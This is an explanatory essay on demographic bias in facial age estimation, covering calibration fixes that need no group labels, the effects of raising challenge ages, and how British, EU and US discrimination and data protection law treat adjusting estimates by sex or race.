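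Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) developed a method of this second kind in *Multiaccuracy* and tested it on gender detection. A simple learning program, the auditor, searches for features of the pictures that predict the classifier's mistakes. The method adjusts the predictions for pictures with those features, then repeats the search. Kim and colleagues report that accuracy improved for minority groups, although the method received no labels for race or gender. The auditor worked better with a general description of each picture than with the classifier's internal one, perhaps because the internal one had lost useful detail.

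*Multiaccuracy* requires only that a group's average probability be right. This is weaker than calibration and can miss a wider spread.

Software that isn't given group labels may still treat groups differently. If a pattern around the eyes and cheekbones is common among East African girls and rare elsewhere, correcting for that pattern has much the same effect as correcting for East African girls. The correction also applies to girls with the same features whom a rule based on birthplace would miss. Whether it counts as using a protected attribute is a legal question.

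Developers also need group labels to check whether the correction worked. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) notes that no method can guarantee multicalibration without data on people's true groups.

### Calibration among similar faces

*FairCal* was an early attempt to calibrate face matching without group labels at any stage. It converts each picture into a list of numbers describing the face and sorts the pictures into 100 clusters of similar faces. It then fits a calibration curve for each cluster. For a new pair of pictures, it uses the curve for their cluster, or a weighted average of two curves if the pictures are in different clusters.

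In one test, the calibration error was 6.4 with a single curve for everyone, 1.2 with separate curves for each ethnic group, and 1.4 with FairCal's clusters. In another test, at an overall false match rate of 5 percent, the original system was 15 times as likely to produce a false match for Black people as for white people. FairCal reduced this ratio to 1.2. FairCal helped less with a stronger recognition model, whose calibration error fell only from 2.6 to 2.5.

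Brown and Russell's *adaptive calibration* (June 2026) replaces the clusters with a correction that varies smoothly from one kind of face to another. The linear version calculates the match probability directly from the similarity score and the numbers describing the two faces. The density version starts with Platt scaling and adds a correction that also depends on how many similar faces the calibration data contain. The table gives the worst-served group's Brier score (lower is better) for one recognition model on three public data sets.

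| Method | RFW | BFW | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate curve for each group | 0.072 | 0.042 | 0.122 |
| FairCal | 0.068 | 0.042 | 0.109 |
| Adaptive calibration, linear | 0.065 | 0.043 | 0.098 |
| Adaptive calibration, density | 0.062 | 0.043 | 0.105 |

On two of the three data sets, adaptive calibration did better than curves that used people's actual groups, probably because faces vary widely within each group. Over nine combinations of data set and recognition model, the linear version averaged 0.067 and FairCal 0.073. In five of the nine, it also made the software better at separating matches from non-matches in every group.

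The method still needs many examples of each kind of face. When Brown and Russell kept only 5 percent of the African pairs in one test's calibration data, the linear version's Brier score for that group rose from 0.066 to 0.077. Plain Platt scaling, which ignores the kind of face, stayed at 0.075.

Both papers are about matching identities, and nobody seems to have published a test of either method on age estimation. A developer could adapt them by fitting a curve from estimated age to the probability of being a minor within each cluster of similar faces, but the results might differ from those in the papers. With 100 clusters, the rule of thumb of 100 minors and 100 adults per curve would require 20,000 people of known age. The clusters might also group people by how old they look, leaving some clusters with almost no minors. Each curve would also reflect the age mix of its cluster, so a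 customer's probability of being a minor would again depend on the ages of people who resemble them.

David and colleagues' method for setting age ranges is a more modest correction, but it doesn't require demographic groups and has at least been tested on age estimation. The developer multiplies the model's stated uncertainty for each face by a factor, which is chosen for each five-year band of estimated age to reach a target error rate. If the model reports higher uncertainty for faces it estimates poorly, those faces get wider ranges, which corrects part of the difference in spread between groups. The method can't correct a shift in the estimates that the model's uncertainty doesn't reflect.

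### One higher challenge age for everyone

Many operators raise the challenge age for everyone instead of correcting each group separately. The table shows the effect on 16-year-olds in the two groups with a standard deviation of 2.5 years.

| Challenge age | Accepted, no shift | Accepted, two years too old | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 21% | 50% | 29 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 5.5% | 21% | 16 | 3.9 |
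| 22 | 0.82% | 5.5% | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 24 | 0.07% | 0.82% | 0.75 | 12 |

The gap shrinks while the ratio grows, the same pattern that Lighthouse Reports found in Cognitec's results. The reason lies in the shape of the bell curves. One is centred on 16 and the other on 18. At an estimate of $x$, the shifted group's curve is higher than the other by a factor of

$$e^{\,2(x-17)/2.5^2} = e^{\,0.32(x-17)}$$

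Above 17, this factor is greater than 1, so each increase in the challenge age stops more children from the shifted group than from the other, and the gap narrows. But the factor grows by 38 percent with every year, so the shifted group makes up a growing share of the few children who still get through. A difference in spread has an even stronger effect. With no shift and standard deviations of 2.5 and 3.5 years, the ratio rises from 1.3 at a challenge age of 18 to 16 at 24.

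Raising the challenge age still greatly reduces the number of children who get through. Out of 10,000 16-year-olds in the shifted group, 5,000 get through when the challenge age is 18 and 82 when it is 24. If the operator subtracted the shift but kept the challenge age at 18, 2,100 would get through. An operator who cares about the number of children harmed should raise the challenge age first, and a ratio of 12 isn't a reason to lower it again.

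Young adults are the main group referred for a further age check, and the rate differs between the two demographic groups. At a challenge age of 24, the системa refers 35 percent of 25-year-olds in the unshifted group and 12 percent in the shifted one. It refers hardly any 30-year-olds in either group.

### What happens after a referral

Any method that protects more children by referring more people to a further check depends on how well that check works. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* reports that, in the Indian identity programme's test, software with a strict cut-off at 18 wrongly classed 5.7 percent of minors as adults and 2.4 percent of adults as minors. With a margin of 1.8 years on either side, these rates fell to 2.2 and 0.8 percent, because the software left cases inside the margin to a document check. The lower rates don't include any mistakes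 made in the document check. The difference in average error between the sexes was largest from ages 15 to 20, so the same margin probably protects girls less well than boys.

A poor follow-up check can undo the protection. Suppose 5 percent of referred minors get through with a borrowed card. At a challenge age of 24, 5.1 percent of 16-year-olds in the unshifted group would then get in, compared with 5.8 percent in the shifted group. The twelvefold ratio from the face scan almost disappears, but only because the card check lets in many more children than the scan does. Improving the card check would protect far more children than correcting the scan by group.

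The availability of documents matters as much for adults. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of adults in the toy model's baseline group have no accepted document, compared with 20 percent in the group whose estimates are a year too old. Subtracting the shift raises the second group's referral rate for 20-year-olds from 34 to 54 percent, the same as in the baseline group. But the share of these 20-year-olds whom the site shuts out for lack of a document also rises, from 6.8 to 10.8 percent, compared with 2.7 percent in the baseline group. A correction that equalises referrals can therefore make exclusion more unequal, unless the operator also offers a check that people without documents can pass.

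Another face scan is a poor substitute for that check. If a 16-year-old has a 5 percent chance of passing each scan and the results are independent, the chance of passing at least once in four attempts is 19 percent. Staff who judge age by eye may make the same mistake as the software when a girl looks older than she is. Evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as confirmation from a bank or a school, avoids both problems, but only for people who already have a record with such an institution.

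## Discrimination law: adjusting an estimate by sex or race

An operator who subtracts a year from girls' estimates, or sets a higher challenge age for people born in East Africa, treats some customers differently because of their sex or race. Discrimination law restricts this in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Leaving a known gap between groups uncorrected is also a legal risk, because a check that asks far more women than men for documents can be unlawful even if it uses one challenge age for everyone.

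*Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. *Indirect discrimination* means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough reason. The rough American equivalents are disparate treatment and disparate impact. An operator can defend a rule that disadvantages one group by showing that it is a proportionate way to keep children out. British and EU law offer almost no such defence for direct discrimination by sex or race, so adjusting estimates by sex or race to correct a gap can be legally riskier than leaving the gap in place.

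None of the cases below concerned age estimation, so they apply only by analogy. POST advises that the Equality Act "may also apply" if the software works less well for certain groups. It adds that courts have not tested how the human rights principles on privacy and expression apply to this technology.

### The Equality Act

Britain's Equality Act 2010, as in force in August 2026, covers anyone who provides a service to the public, free or paid, or carries out a public function (section 29). That includes websites, supermarkets and the Home Office. Section 13 bans direct discrimination. An operator may justify direct discrimination by age, but not by race or sex. Race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins, so adjusting an estimate by skin tone or region of birth would probably count as adjusting it by race.

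People whom a classifier mislabels can claim too. According to the explanatory notes to the Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination covers people wrongly thought to have a protected characteristic. If software mistakes a man for a woman and therefore sends him for a document check, he could bring a sex discrimination claim.

To prove indirect discrimination under section 19, a claimant has to show that a rule applies to everyone, puts people who share her attribute at a particular disadvantage, and puts her at that disadvantage. The operator then has to show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A 24-year-old East European woman might point to her group's low pass rate in Biometric Update's averages. Protecting children is clearly a legitimate aim, so her claim would depend on proportionality, including whether the shop could have bought a product with a smaller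 gap or given her a quicker way to prove her age. Section 19 doesn't require the operator to have known about the gap, but an operator who knew and did nothing would find the rule harder to defend.

A child whom the check wrongly lets through has a less certain claim against a website, because the site gave her the service she asked for. She would have to persuade a court that losing the protection of the age check is itself a disadvantage. Disadvantage is much easier to show at the border, where a child classed as an adult may lose suitable housing. Her claim against the website would also have to rest on sex or race, because the Act's rules on services don't protect under-18s from age discrimination.

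An indirect discrimination claim based on sex or race could fail for East African girls, for whom Cognitec's older software did worst, because section 19 considers one attribute at a time. A disadvantage for one combination of sex and region can disappear in the averages for each sex and each region, just as miscalibration can. Section 14 would allow a claim for direct discrimination because of a combination of two attributes, such as sex and race, but it is not in force.

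Since January 2024, section 19A has allowed people outside the disadvantaged group to claim if the same rule puts them at substantively the same disadvantage. A young-looking man whom the software repeatedly refers might therefore be able to rely on the disadvantage it causes women.

### Acting on a generalisation that is true

The House of Lords dealt with accurate generalisations about a group in the Roma Rights case of 2004. In July 2001, British immigration officers at Prague Airport began questioning passengers bound for Britain, to stop people who intended to claim asylum from boarding. Most Czech asylum seekers were Roma. On 51 days in early 2002, an observer from a Roma rights organisation counted the passengers for most flights. By his count, officers turned away 68 of 78 Roma and 14 of 6,170 others. They took 80 percent of the Roma and less than 1 percent of the others to a second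 interview area.

A majority of the Court of Appeal had found no discrimination, reasoning that officers were suspicious of Roma because they were likely to seek asylum, not because they were Roma. The House of Lords disagreed. Baroness Hale accepted that officers had good reason to be suspicious, but said they knew whom to suspect only because the passengers were Roma. She wrote that a supplier must not assume that an individual has the characteristics of a group, even if most of its members do. Lord Carswell added that officers had to question everyone in the same way until something about the individual gave them reason to go further.

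The House of Lords applied the Race Relations Act 1976, but section 13 of the Equality Act has the same structure. The ruling is a serious obstacle to using each group's age mix. If a site sends a 20-year-old for a document check because half its users from her community are minors, it subjects her to a more searching check based on what is true of others, much as the officers in Prague did.

Correcting for a shift is easier to defend because it generalises about the software's mistakes. Section 23 requires a comparison between people whose circumstances are not materially different, and the result may depend on which circumstances count. In the earlier example, the software overestimates one group's ages by two years. With the correction, the site refers a member of that group whose raw estimate is 23, but accepts someone from the other group with the same raw estimate. The first person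 is treated worse if the right comparison is between people with equal raw estimates. The operator would argue for comparing people of equal age, since the correction gives 20-year-olds in both groups the same referral rate.

The first comparison is closer to the one in the Roma Rights case, where Baroness Hale asked whether a non-Roma passenger in similar circumstances would have received the same treatment. The correction also applies to people whose ages the software would have estimated correctly without it. A British court would therefore probably treat the correction as direct discrimination, although the operator's argument is reasonable.

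A good motive wouldn't be a defence. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay 75 pence while his wife, also 61, got in free. The House of Lords held that this was sex discrimination, although the council only wanted to help pensioners. A challenge age of 24 for women and 22 for men would be a similar rule.

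One possible defence is positive action. Section 158 allows proportionate measures to meet the needs of people who share a protected attribute, if the operator reasonably thinks those needs are different. An operator could argue that girls whom the software overestimates need a higher challenge age to get the same protection as boys. But this would burden women aged 18 to 24, and a court would ask whether better software or a higher challenge age for everyone could have met the need.

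### The immigration exception and the duty to test

The Home Office has more freedom than a website to adjust by origin. Under Part 4 (Immigration) of Schedule 3 to the Act, as it stood in June 2023, the ban in section 29 does not apply to some immigration decisions that discriminate by nationality or by ethnic or national origins. This exception covers only decisions made by a minister personally, or by an official acting under a minister's authorisation or under immigration legislation.

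This exception doesn't extend to colour or sex. With the right authorisation, the Home Office could probably correct the estimates for people from West Africa, but not for people with darker skin or for girls. The leaked report found larger errors for female faces as well as for people from Sub-Saharan Africa, so the department could lawfully correct only part of the problem this way. Inferring origin from a photograph would also be risky, because a classifier may rely on skin colour to do so.

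The exception also protects only officials who act under it. In 2001, ministers authorised immigration officers to examine Roma more rigorously than others, but the government said that the officers in Prague were not using that authorisation. The House of Lords therefore judged their conduct under the ordinary ban on discrimination.

Under section 149, public authorities have a separate *public sector equality duty* to have due regard to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to live facial recognition, which South Wales Police had used to look for people on watchlists in public places. The police lost on this ground because they had never satisfied themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was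 free of unacceptable racial or sex bias.

The judges had no evidence that this particular software was biased. The lower court had treated that as a reason to reject the claim, which the Court of Appeal called putting "the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to make authorities find out. It also rejected four other answers:

- An officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The duty concerns the process of making policy, and people make mistakes in identification too.
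- The manufacturer kept its training data confidential. That might be understandable, but the police could not delegate their duty to the manufacturer.
- An officer had studied 290 alerts and seen no bias. He did not know the sex or race of everyone the cameras had scanned, so he could not calculate error rates.
- The police were only running a trial. If anything, the court thought, it was more important to gather the information before or during a trial.

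The first answer resembles the Home Office's description of age estimation as an "assistive tool". After *Bridges*, the department can't rely on that description instead of testing the tool by sex and race, ideally on pictures like those officers will take at the border. But the duty does not require equal error rates. If the department has considered the evidence rigorously, it can decide how much weight to give equality against other aims.

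Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has done so. In the letter published by Human Rights Watch, 63 organisations complain that the Home Office has refused or failed to publish any equality impact assessment. In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) present *Bridges* as a case about whether the government or the person affected has to test for discrimination and prove it. This matters here because an asylum seeker can't run the software on thousands of faces to show that it overestimates the ages of people like her.

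Even a department that finds a gap can't cite the Public Sector Equality Duty as permission to adjust estimates by sex or race. Under section 149(6) of the Equality Act 2010, complying with the duty may involve treating some people more favourably, but this does not permit conduct the Act otherwise prohibits. Schedule 18 also makes an exception for immigration matters, removing the duty to advance equality of opportunity for age, religion, nationality and ethnic or national origins. Departments must still consider the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, and the whole duty still applies to sex and colour.

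### European Union law and the insurance ruling

The Race Equality Directive of 2000 requires EU member states to ban discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in several areas, including goods and services offered to the public. It doesn't cover differences of treatment based on nationality or affect the rules on entry and residence for people from outside the EU. A 2004 directive requires a similar ban on sex discrimination in goods and services. It lets a provider serve only or mainly one sex for a legitimate reason, as a women's refuge does, but has no general exception for providers with accurate statistics.

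Insurers did have such an exception. The 2004 directive let member states allow different premiums for men and women where reliable data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012. The court reasoned that an exception with no end date worked against the directive's aim of equal premiums, not that the statistics were wrong.

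The ruling concerns insurance, but an age check that used the share of minors among female customers would also rely on group statistics. If insurers can't use young men's higher accident rate to charge them more, a website will struggle to justify asking women for documents because a larger share of its female visitors are minors.

The guidelines that the European Commission issued to insurers after the ruling give some support for correcting a shift by sex. They allow an insurer to consider sex when interpreting certain health information because, for example, a family history of breast cancer means a different risk for a woman than for a man. An operator could argue that an estimate of 19 likewise points to a different age for a girl than for a boy. But the guidelines aren't binding, and this passage relies on physiological differences, so it would fit a gap caused by earlier puberty better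 than one caused by a developer's shortage of pictures of girls. It also doesn't support correcting by race.

### Government bodies in the United States

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds government bodies but not private companies. It would apply if a state ran age checks itself or passed a law that set different challenge ages for women and men. A private site doesn't become subject to it merely because a state law requires the site to check ages.

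A government rule that distinguishes by sex must serve an important aim and be substantially related to it. The Supreme Court set this test in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a case about Oklahoma's different beer-buying ages for men and women. The state's best figures showed that police had arrested 2 percent of men aged 18 to 20 for drink-driving, about eleven times the 0.18 percent rate for women. The rule stopped every young man from buying beer because of that 2 percent, which the Court called an "unduly tenuous" fit.

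A higher challenge age for one sex could face the same objection. Suppose women and girls need a challenge age of 24 instead of 22, and a tenth of them are 16 and the rest 20. Only about 2 percent of those sent for a document check because of the extra two years would be minors. If half were 16, the share would rise to 14 percent. The state could also point out that showing a card is a much smaller burden than waiting three years to buy beer. The outcome is uncertain and would probably depend on whether a higher challenge age for everyone could have achieved the same protection.

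Courts apply a much stricter test to race. The government must have a compelling interest and must narrowly tailor its use of race to that interest. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court applied this test to admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina and found both systems unlawful. It held that race may not count against an applicant or operate as a stereotype. It also criticised the universities' racial categories as imprecise. One "Asian" category covered both South and East Asians, and it was unclear where applicants from the Middle East belonged.

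A state age check that adjusted by race would very probably fail strict scrutiny. Protecting children is a compelling interest, but a higher cutoff for one racial group would disadvantage that group's adults. The categories used in age estimation, such as Persona's four races and NIST's six regions, have similar weaknesses. The state would also have to explain why it couldn't retrain the software or raise the challenge age for everyone instead.

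Leaving a calibration gap between demographic groups uncorrected carries little constitutional risk. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral rule does not violate equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another. A claimant has to prove a discriminatory purpose.

### Private services and employers in the United States

Federal law only partly covers discrimination by private services. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment, but it doesn't cover sex discrimination or most shops, and courts have often refused to apply it to websites. Section 1981, an older statute, gives people of every race the same right to make contracts. It applies to private businesses, but only to intentional discrimination. It could therefore cover a racial adjustment that stopped a customer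 from buying something, but not an unintended difference in the software's accuracy between races.

State law provides most of the protection against sex discrimination by shops and websites. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers businesses of every kind, and in *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985) the state's supreme court held that it prohibits discounts for women. A higher challenge age for women would be hard to defend in California.

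Employers face stricter federal rules. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against the Los Angeles water and power department, which had required women to pay almost 15 percent more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the generalisation but held that federal employment law protects individuals, and many women would not live as long as the average man. A 1991 amendment prohibits employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

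The 1991 wording describes two of the corrections in age estimation almost exactly, but it applies only to selecting people for jobs and promotions, so it does not cover a supermarket checking a customer's age. The ban might cover a factory that scans job applicants to exclude under-18s from dangerous work, if a court considered the scan an employment-related test.

US employment law also covers disparate impact, where an employer can be liable for a neutral test that disadvantages one group without adequate justification. Under a rule of thumb adopted in 1978, federal agencies look more closely if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's. In Biometric Update's averages for 24-year-olds, the pass rate for East European women was 0.73 times the rate for East African men, which is below four fifths.

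Manish Raghavan and Pauline Kim warn in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination and often flags the wrong practices. In an age check, its result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If 98 percent of one group's adults pass and 95 percent of another's do, the ratio of pass rates is 0.97, well above four-fifths, but the second group's adults have to show documents two and a half times as often. For minors, a higher pass rate means less protection, so the rule would treat the least protected children as the favoured group.

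Federal policy has moved away from disparate impact since 2025. In April of that year, President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority and to eliminate this form of liability as far as the law allows. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Neither step repeals a statute, so employees can still sue for disparate impact under federal employment law. But even before 2025, no general federal statute applied disparate impact to sex or race gaps in shops' or websites' age checks. These operators could therefore break federal law by adjusting estimates by race, but probably would not by leaving the gap.

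### Three designs compared

To correct a gap, an operator or developer can set a higher cutoff for one group, subtract that group's shift from its estimates, or use a model fitted with group data that receives no group label when in use. The table gives the likely legal position of each option.

| Setting | Higher cutoff for one group | Subtracting a group's shift | Model blind to group in use |
|---|---|---|---|
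| Private service, Britain | Probably direct discrimination | Probably direct discrimination, but more arguable | Probably lawful unless a remaining gap is unjustified |
| Home Office, by national origin | Possible with authorisation | Possible with authorisation | Probably lawful, with a duty to test |
| Private service, EU | Probably direct discrimination | By race, probably direct discrimination; by sex, arguable | Probably lawful unless a remaining gap is unjustified |
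| Government body, US | By race, very probably unlawful; by sex, doubtful | By race, probably unlawful; by sex, arguable | Probably lawful |
| Private service, US | By race, risky; by sex, depends on state law | By race, risky; by sex, depends on state law | Probably lawful |

The first two designs can lead to the same decisions. If a group's estimates are two years too high, subtracting two years and applying a cutoff of 22 refers the same people as leaving the estimates alone and applying a cutoff of 24. It would be odd if only one were lawful. It would make more sense to distinguish adjustments that correct the software's error from those that reflect the group's age mix.

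Hellman argues that US law restricts the use of race and sex in algorithms less than many designers assume, and that their assumption makes algorithms less fair and less accurate than they could be. She analyzes different thresholds separately from different "tracks" within an algorithm, where a protected attribute affects how the algorithm uses other information. Subtracting a shift looks like a different track, although in this example a different threshold could produce the same result.

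Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) asks whether such corrections are adverse actions "because of" a protected attribute, and looks to affirmative action law for a defence. Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* disputes the assumption behind this approach, that any correction that takes race into account is disparate treatment unless affirmative action law justifies it. Her argument became more important after *Students for Fair Admissions*, which greatly weakened the affirmative action defence for government bodies and organisations that receive federal money.

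Kim's approach seems most promising where the developer uses race to find and repair a fault before anyone uses the software. It is less convincing for a system that looks up each customer's race and adjusts the result. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that automatically gave applicants from certain minorities 20 points. Automatically taking two years off an estimate because of the customer's race looks similar, even though the purpose is accuracy.

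The third design avoids this comparison because the same photograph gets the same estimate whoever the customer is. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) recommends this approach, which it calls "disparate learning processes", for reducing bias in hiring while complying with federal employment law. It compares the approach to auditing procedures that the law already accepts. The Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) also supports it. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than black candidates, and the Court held this unlawful. But it added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Retraining an age estimator before its release is closer to designing an exam than to discarding the results.

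In Britain, the third design would also be easier to reconcile with the Roma Rights case, since the operator doesn't treat anyone with extra suspicion because of their origin. *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) proposes that discrimination is direct when the decision-maker regards someone's protected attribute as a reason for treating them adversely. An operator who sets a higher cutoff for East Africans does this, but one who runs a retrained model on every face does not, even if the developer considered East African faces when building it.

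Removing the label doesn't guarantee that a model ignores the group. In *James*, the council's rule mentioned pension age and not sex, yet the House of Lords found direct discrimination because pension age depended on sex. Software can usually tell sex from a face, so a model could in effect learn to subtract two years from its estimate for every face it classifies as female. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) examines how EU law on direct discrimination might apply to algorithms, and emphasises that this law generally doesn't allow objective justification. A model that has learned what 17-year-old girls look like seems legally much safer than one that has learned a fixed deduction for women, but an outsider may be unable to tell the two models apart.

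Operators who do not adjust estimates by sex or race could also face claims of direct discrimination. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) challenges the broad consensus that biased algorithms are mainly a matter of indirect discrimination, and argues that some forms of bias in widely used systems might be direct. If a court took that view of an age estimator that persistently misjudged one racial group, the operator could not defend it as a proportionate way to protect children. Such a ruling would be a considerable step, because most of the measured gaps are differences in error rates between overlapping groups that nobody chose to create. But it would give operators a strong reason to demand retrained software.

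An operator who can't retrain the software can still raise the challenge age for everyone, which avoids using sex or race. But if the software estimates one group's ages correctly on average and overestimates another's, the check would refer more young adults from the first group. In Britain and the EU, those adults could claim indirect discrimination, and the operator would have to show that protecting the second group's children required a challenge age that high.

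## Data protection and AI law: collecting and inferring the attributes

A developer who retrains an age estimator to run without demographic group labels still needs those labels to check for gaps between groups. Data protection law restricts how the developer collects and stores them. It places much tighter restrictions on an operator who infers each customer's group during a live age check.

### Sex, ethnicity and skin tone under the GDPR

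The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK GDPR, the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, are nearly identical on the points that matter here. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so anyone who handles it needs a lawful reason. Article 9 also prohibits processing *special category* data unless a listed exception applies. The special categories include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, and biometric data if the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, but they do not include sex or age.

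Article 9 doesn't mention skin tone, so whether it applies depends on what skin tone reveals. Skin tone is only a rough clue to ethnic origin, but the EU's Court of Justice reads "revealing" broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that Article 9 applied to publishing the name of an official's partner because the name could indirectly reveal sexual orientation. A developer who records skin tone as a stand-in for ethnicity should therefore treat it as special category data. A developer who measures how much light a face reflects only to set a camera's exposure has a better argument that Article 9 doesn't apply.

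Explicit consent is the simplest exception for testing. Volunteers can state their ethnicity, agree to its use and withdraw their consent later. Recruiting 16- and 17-year-olds is harder, because the developer may also need their parents' agreement.

Another exception in British law, in Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018, lets an organisation use data on racial or ethnic origin to review whether it treats groups equally. The exception doesn't cover measures or decisions about a particular person. A supermarket could therefore use it to find out whether its software refers too many East European women, but not to adjust an individual customer's age estimate.

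Explicit consent is the most likely exception for live use, and it must be freely given. A site that shuts out everyone who refuses to have their ethnicity inferred would struggle to meet that condition, so it would have to offer an alternative, such as a document check. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects if they rely on special category data. This restriction could matter more at a border than on a website.

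Sex is easier to use because Article 9 doesn't cover it. The operator still needs a lawful basis and may not collect more data than the purpose requires, but the main legal obstacle to a correction by sex is discrimination law.

Guest and colleagues describe a paradox in these rules, under which developers are supposed to collect as little personal data as possible, yet need more faces, including those of children and minorities, to make the estimates accurate for everyone. Synthetic faces could reduce the need for real ones, but Guest and colleagues warn that a model trained on unrealistic faces may not work well on real people. They also ask whether it is acceptable to use synthetic children's faces to test a system that affects real children.

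### Is an age scan biometric data?

Age estimation and face recognition software both turn a face into numbers. Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, those numbers are biometric data if they come from technical processing of a person's physical characteristics and "allow or confirm" unique identification, whether or not anyone uses them for that purpose. Article 9 covers such data only when someone processes it to identify a person.

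Regulators have mostly looked at the purpose of processing to decide whether facial age estimation involves special category data. In 2022 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, worked with Yoti and concluded that it doesn't, because nobody uses it to identify people. The ICO left open whether the numbers computed from a face are biometric data under Article 4(14). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, had taken a similar view in its guidelines on video devices. It considered that Article 9 doesn't apply if a system only detects physical characteristics in order to classify people, for example by age or gender, and creates no template for identifying them.

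In 2024 the ICO added that data may be biometric "if it is possible to identify someone, even if not your intention", however briefly the data exist. The software's ability to identify people therefore matters, and Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, tested it in 14 models. Marshalkin discloses working for Sumsub, a German company whose age estimator was among them.

The test used each model's intermediate values to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The threshold allowed 1 percent of pairs of different people to count as matches. The table shows how many pairs of the same person four of the models missed at that threshold on the easiest of three sets of photographs.

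| Model | Genuine pairs missed | Missed after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (face recognition) | 0.23% | not applicable |
| Sumsub's age estimator | 27% | 2% |
| FairFace (age, gender and race) | 57% | 20% |
| SSR-Net (age) | 95% | 81% |

Marshalkin concludes that the age estimators perform "at or near chance". That fits their results on photographs taken up to 30 years apart, where they missed 96 to 98 percent of genuine pairs, but not the results on the easiest set. Sumsub's model missed only 27 percent of genuine pairs in that set, while a model with no information about identity would miss about 99 percent at the same threshold.

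A better argument is that none of the age estimators would meet the standard for an identification system. NIST's digital identity guidelines allow at most one false match in 10,000 and recommend missing fewer than 5 percent of genuine pairs. At the stricter threshold needed to meet that false-match limit, Sumsub's estimator missed 64 percent of genuine pairs on the easiest set. The ICO interprets unique identification as singling someone out with precision, and matching this inaccurate is far from doing that.

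The last column of the table complicates the argument. It shows results after Marshalkin added a small component to each age estimator and trained that component to recognise people, leaving the estimator unchanged. With this component, Sumsub's estimator missed only 2 percent of the pairs, or 17 percent at the stricter threshold, so the numbers evidently already contained much of the information needed to recognise a face.

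Marshalkin replies that adding the component creates a new face recognition system, and that the same reasoning would make every photograph biometric data. Recital 51 of the GDPR treats photographs as biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow identification. The reply is convincing for software that deletes the numbers within milliseconds. It is weaker if a company stores them or sends them from a phone to a server, where someone could train such a component later.

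A scan may be unlawful even if it involves no biometric data. In July 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, found that cameras estimating customers' ages in tobacco shops were neither necessary nor proportionate. The cameras processed the images locally and stored nothing, but they scanned everyone who came in. Marshalkin points out that CNIL's earlier guidance accepts age estimation online if users consent and the processing is local.

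### Inferring ethnicity undermines the defence

Data revealing ethnic origin are special category data whether or not anybody is identified. An operator who infers ethnicity to correct an age estimate therefore can't rely on the usual defence of age estimation, that the software doesn't identify anyone. The guidelines on video devices also state that Article 9 applies to footage if someone processes it to deduce special category data.

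In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that the ban in Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. An operator whose software puts 12 percent of people in the wrong ethnic group would therefore still be processing special category data about all of them.

The extra component can also weaken the claim that the software can't recognise anyone. Marshalkin limits the conclusion to the types of model tested and accepts that an age estimator built on a face recognition model would retain information about identity. FairCal, adaptive calibration and the best ethnicity classifiers all rely on face recognition models, so an operator who adds one of them to an age check may create biometric data under Article 4(14), even without using it to identify people.

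A retrained model without group labels raises much less doubt under Article 9 than software that assigns every customer to an ethnic group. Its internal numbers probably contain clues to ethnicity, as they do to identity, but nobody extracts them. If unused clues to identity don't make a scan biometric, it would be odd if unused clues to ethnicity made it a record of ethnic origin. Some doubt remains because the Court of Justice reads Article 9 broadly.

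### Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the American law most likely to affect how an age check collects facial data. It requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a biometric identifier, which includes a "scan of hand or face geometry" but not a photograph. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally. Since a 2024 amendment, each person can recover only once for repeated scans, but 10,000 customers could still claim a total of $10 million for negligence.

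In 2024 a federal appeals court in California, ruling on Facebook's "face signatures", held that the Act covers a scan only if it can identify a person. Marshalkin therefore overstates the agreement among courts in saying that they have consistently applied the Act to face geometry taken from photographs, whatever the company uses it for. Illinois courts don't have to follow the 2024 ruling, but if they do, the results in the table above would become important evidence for both sides.

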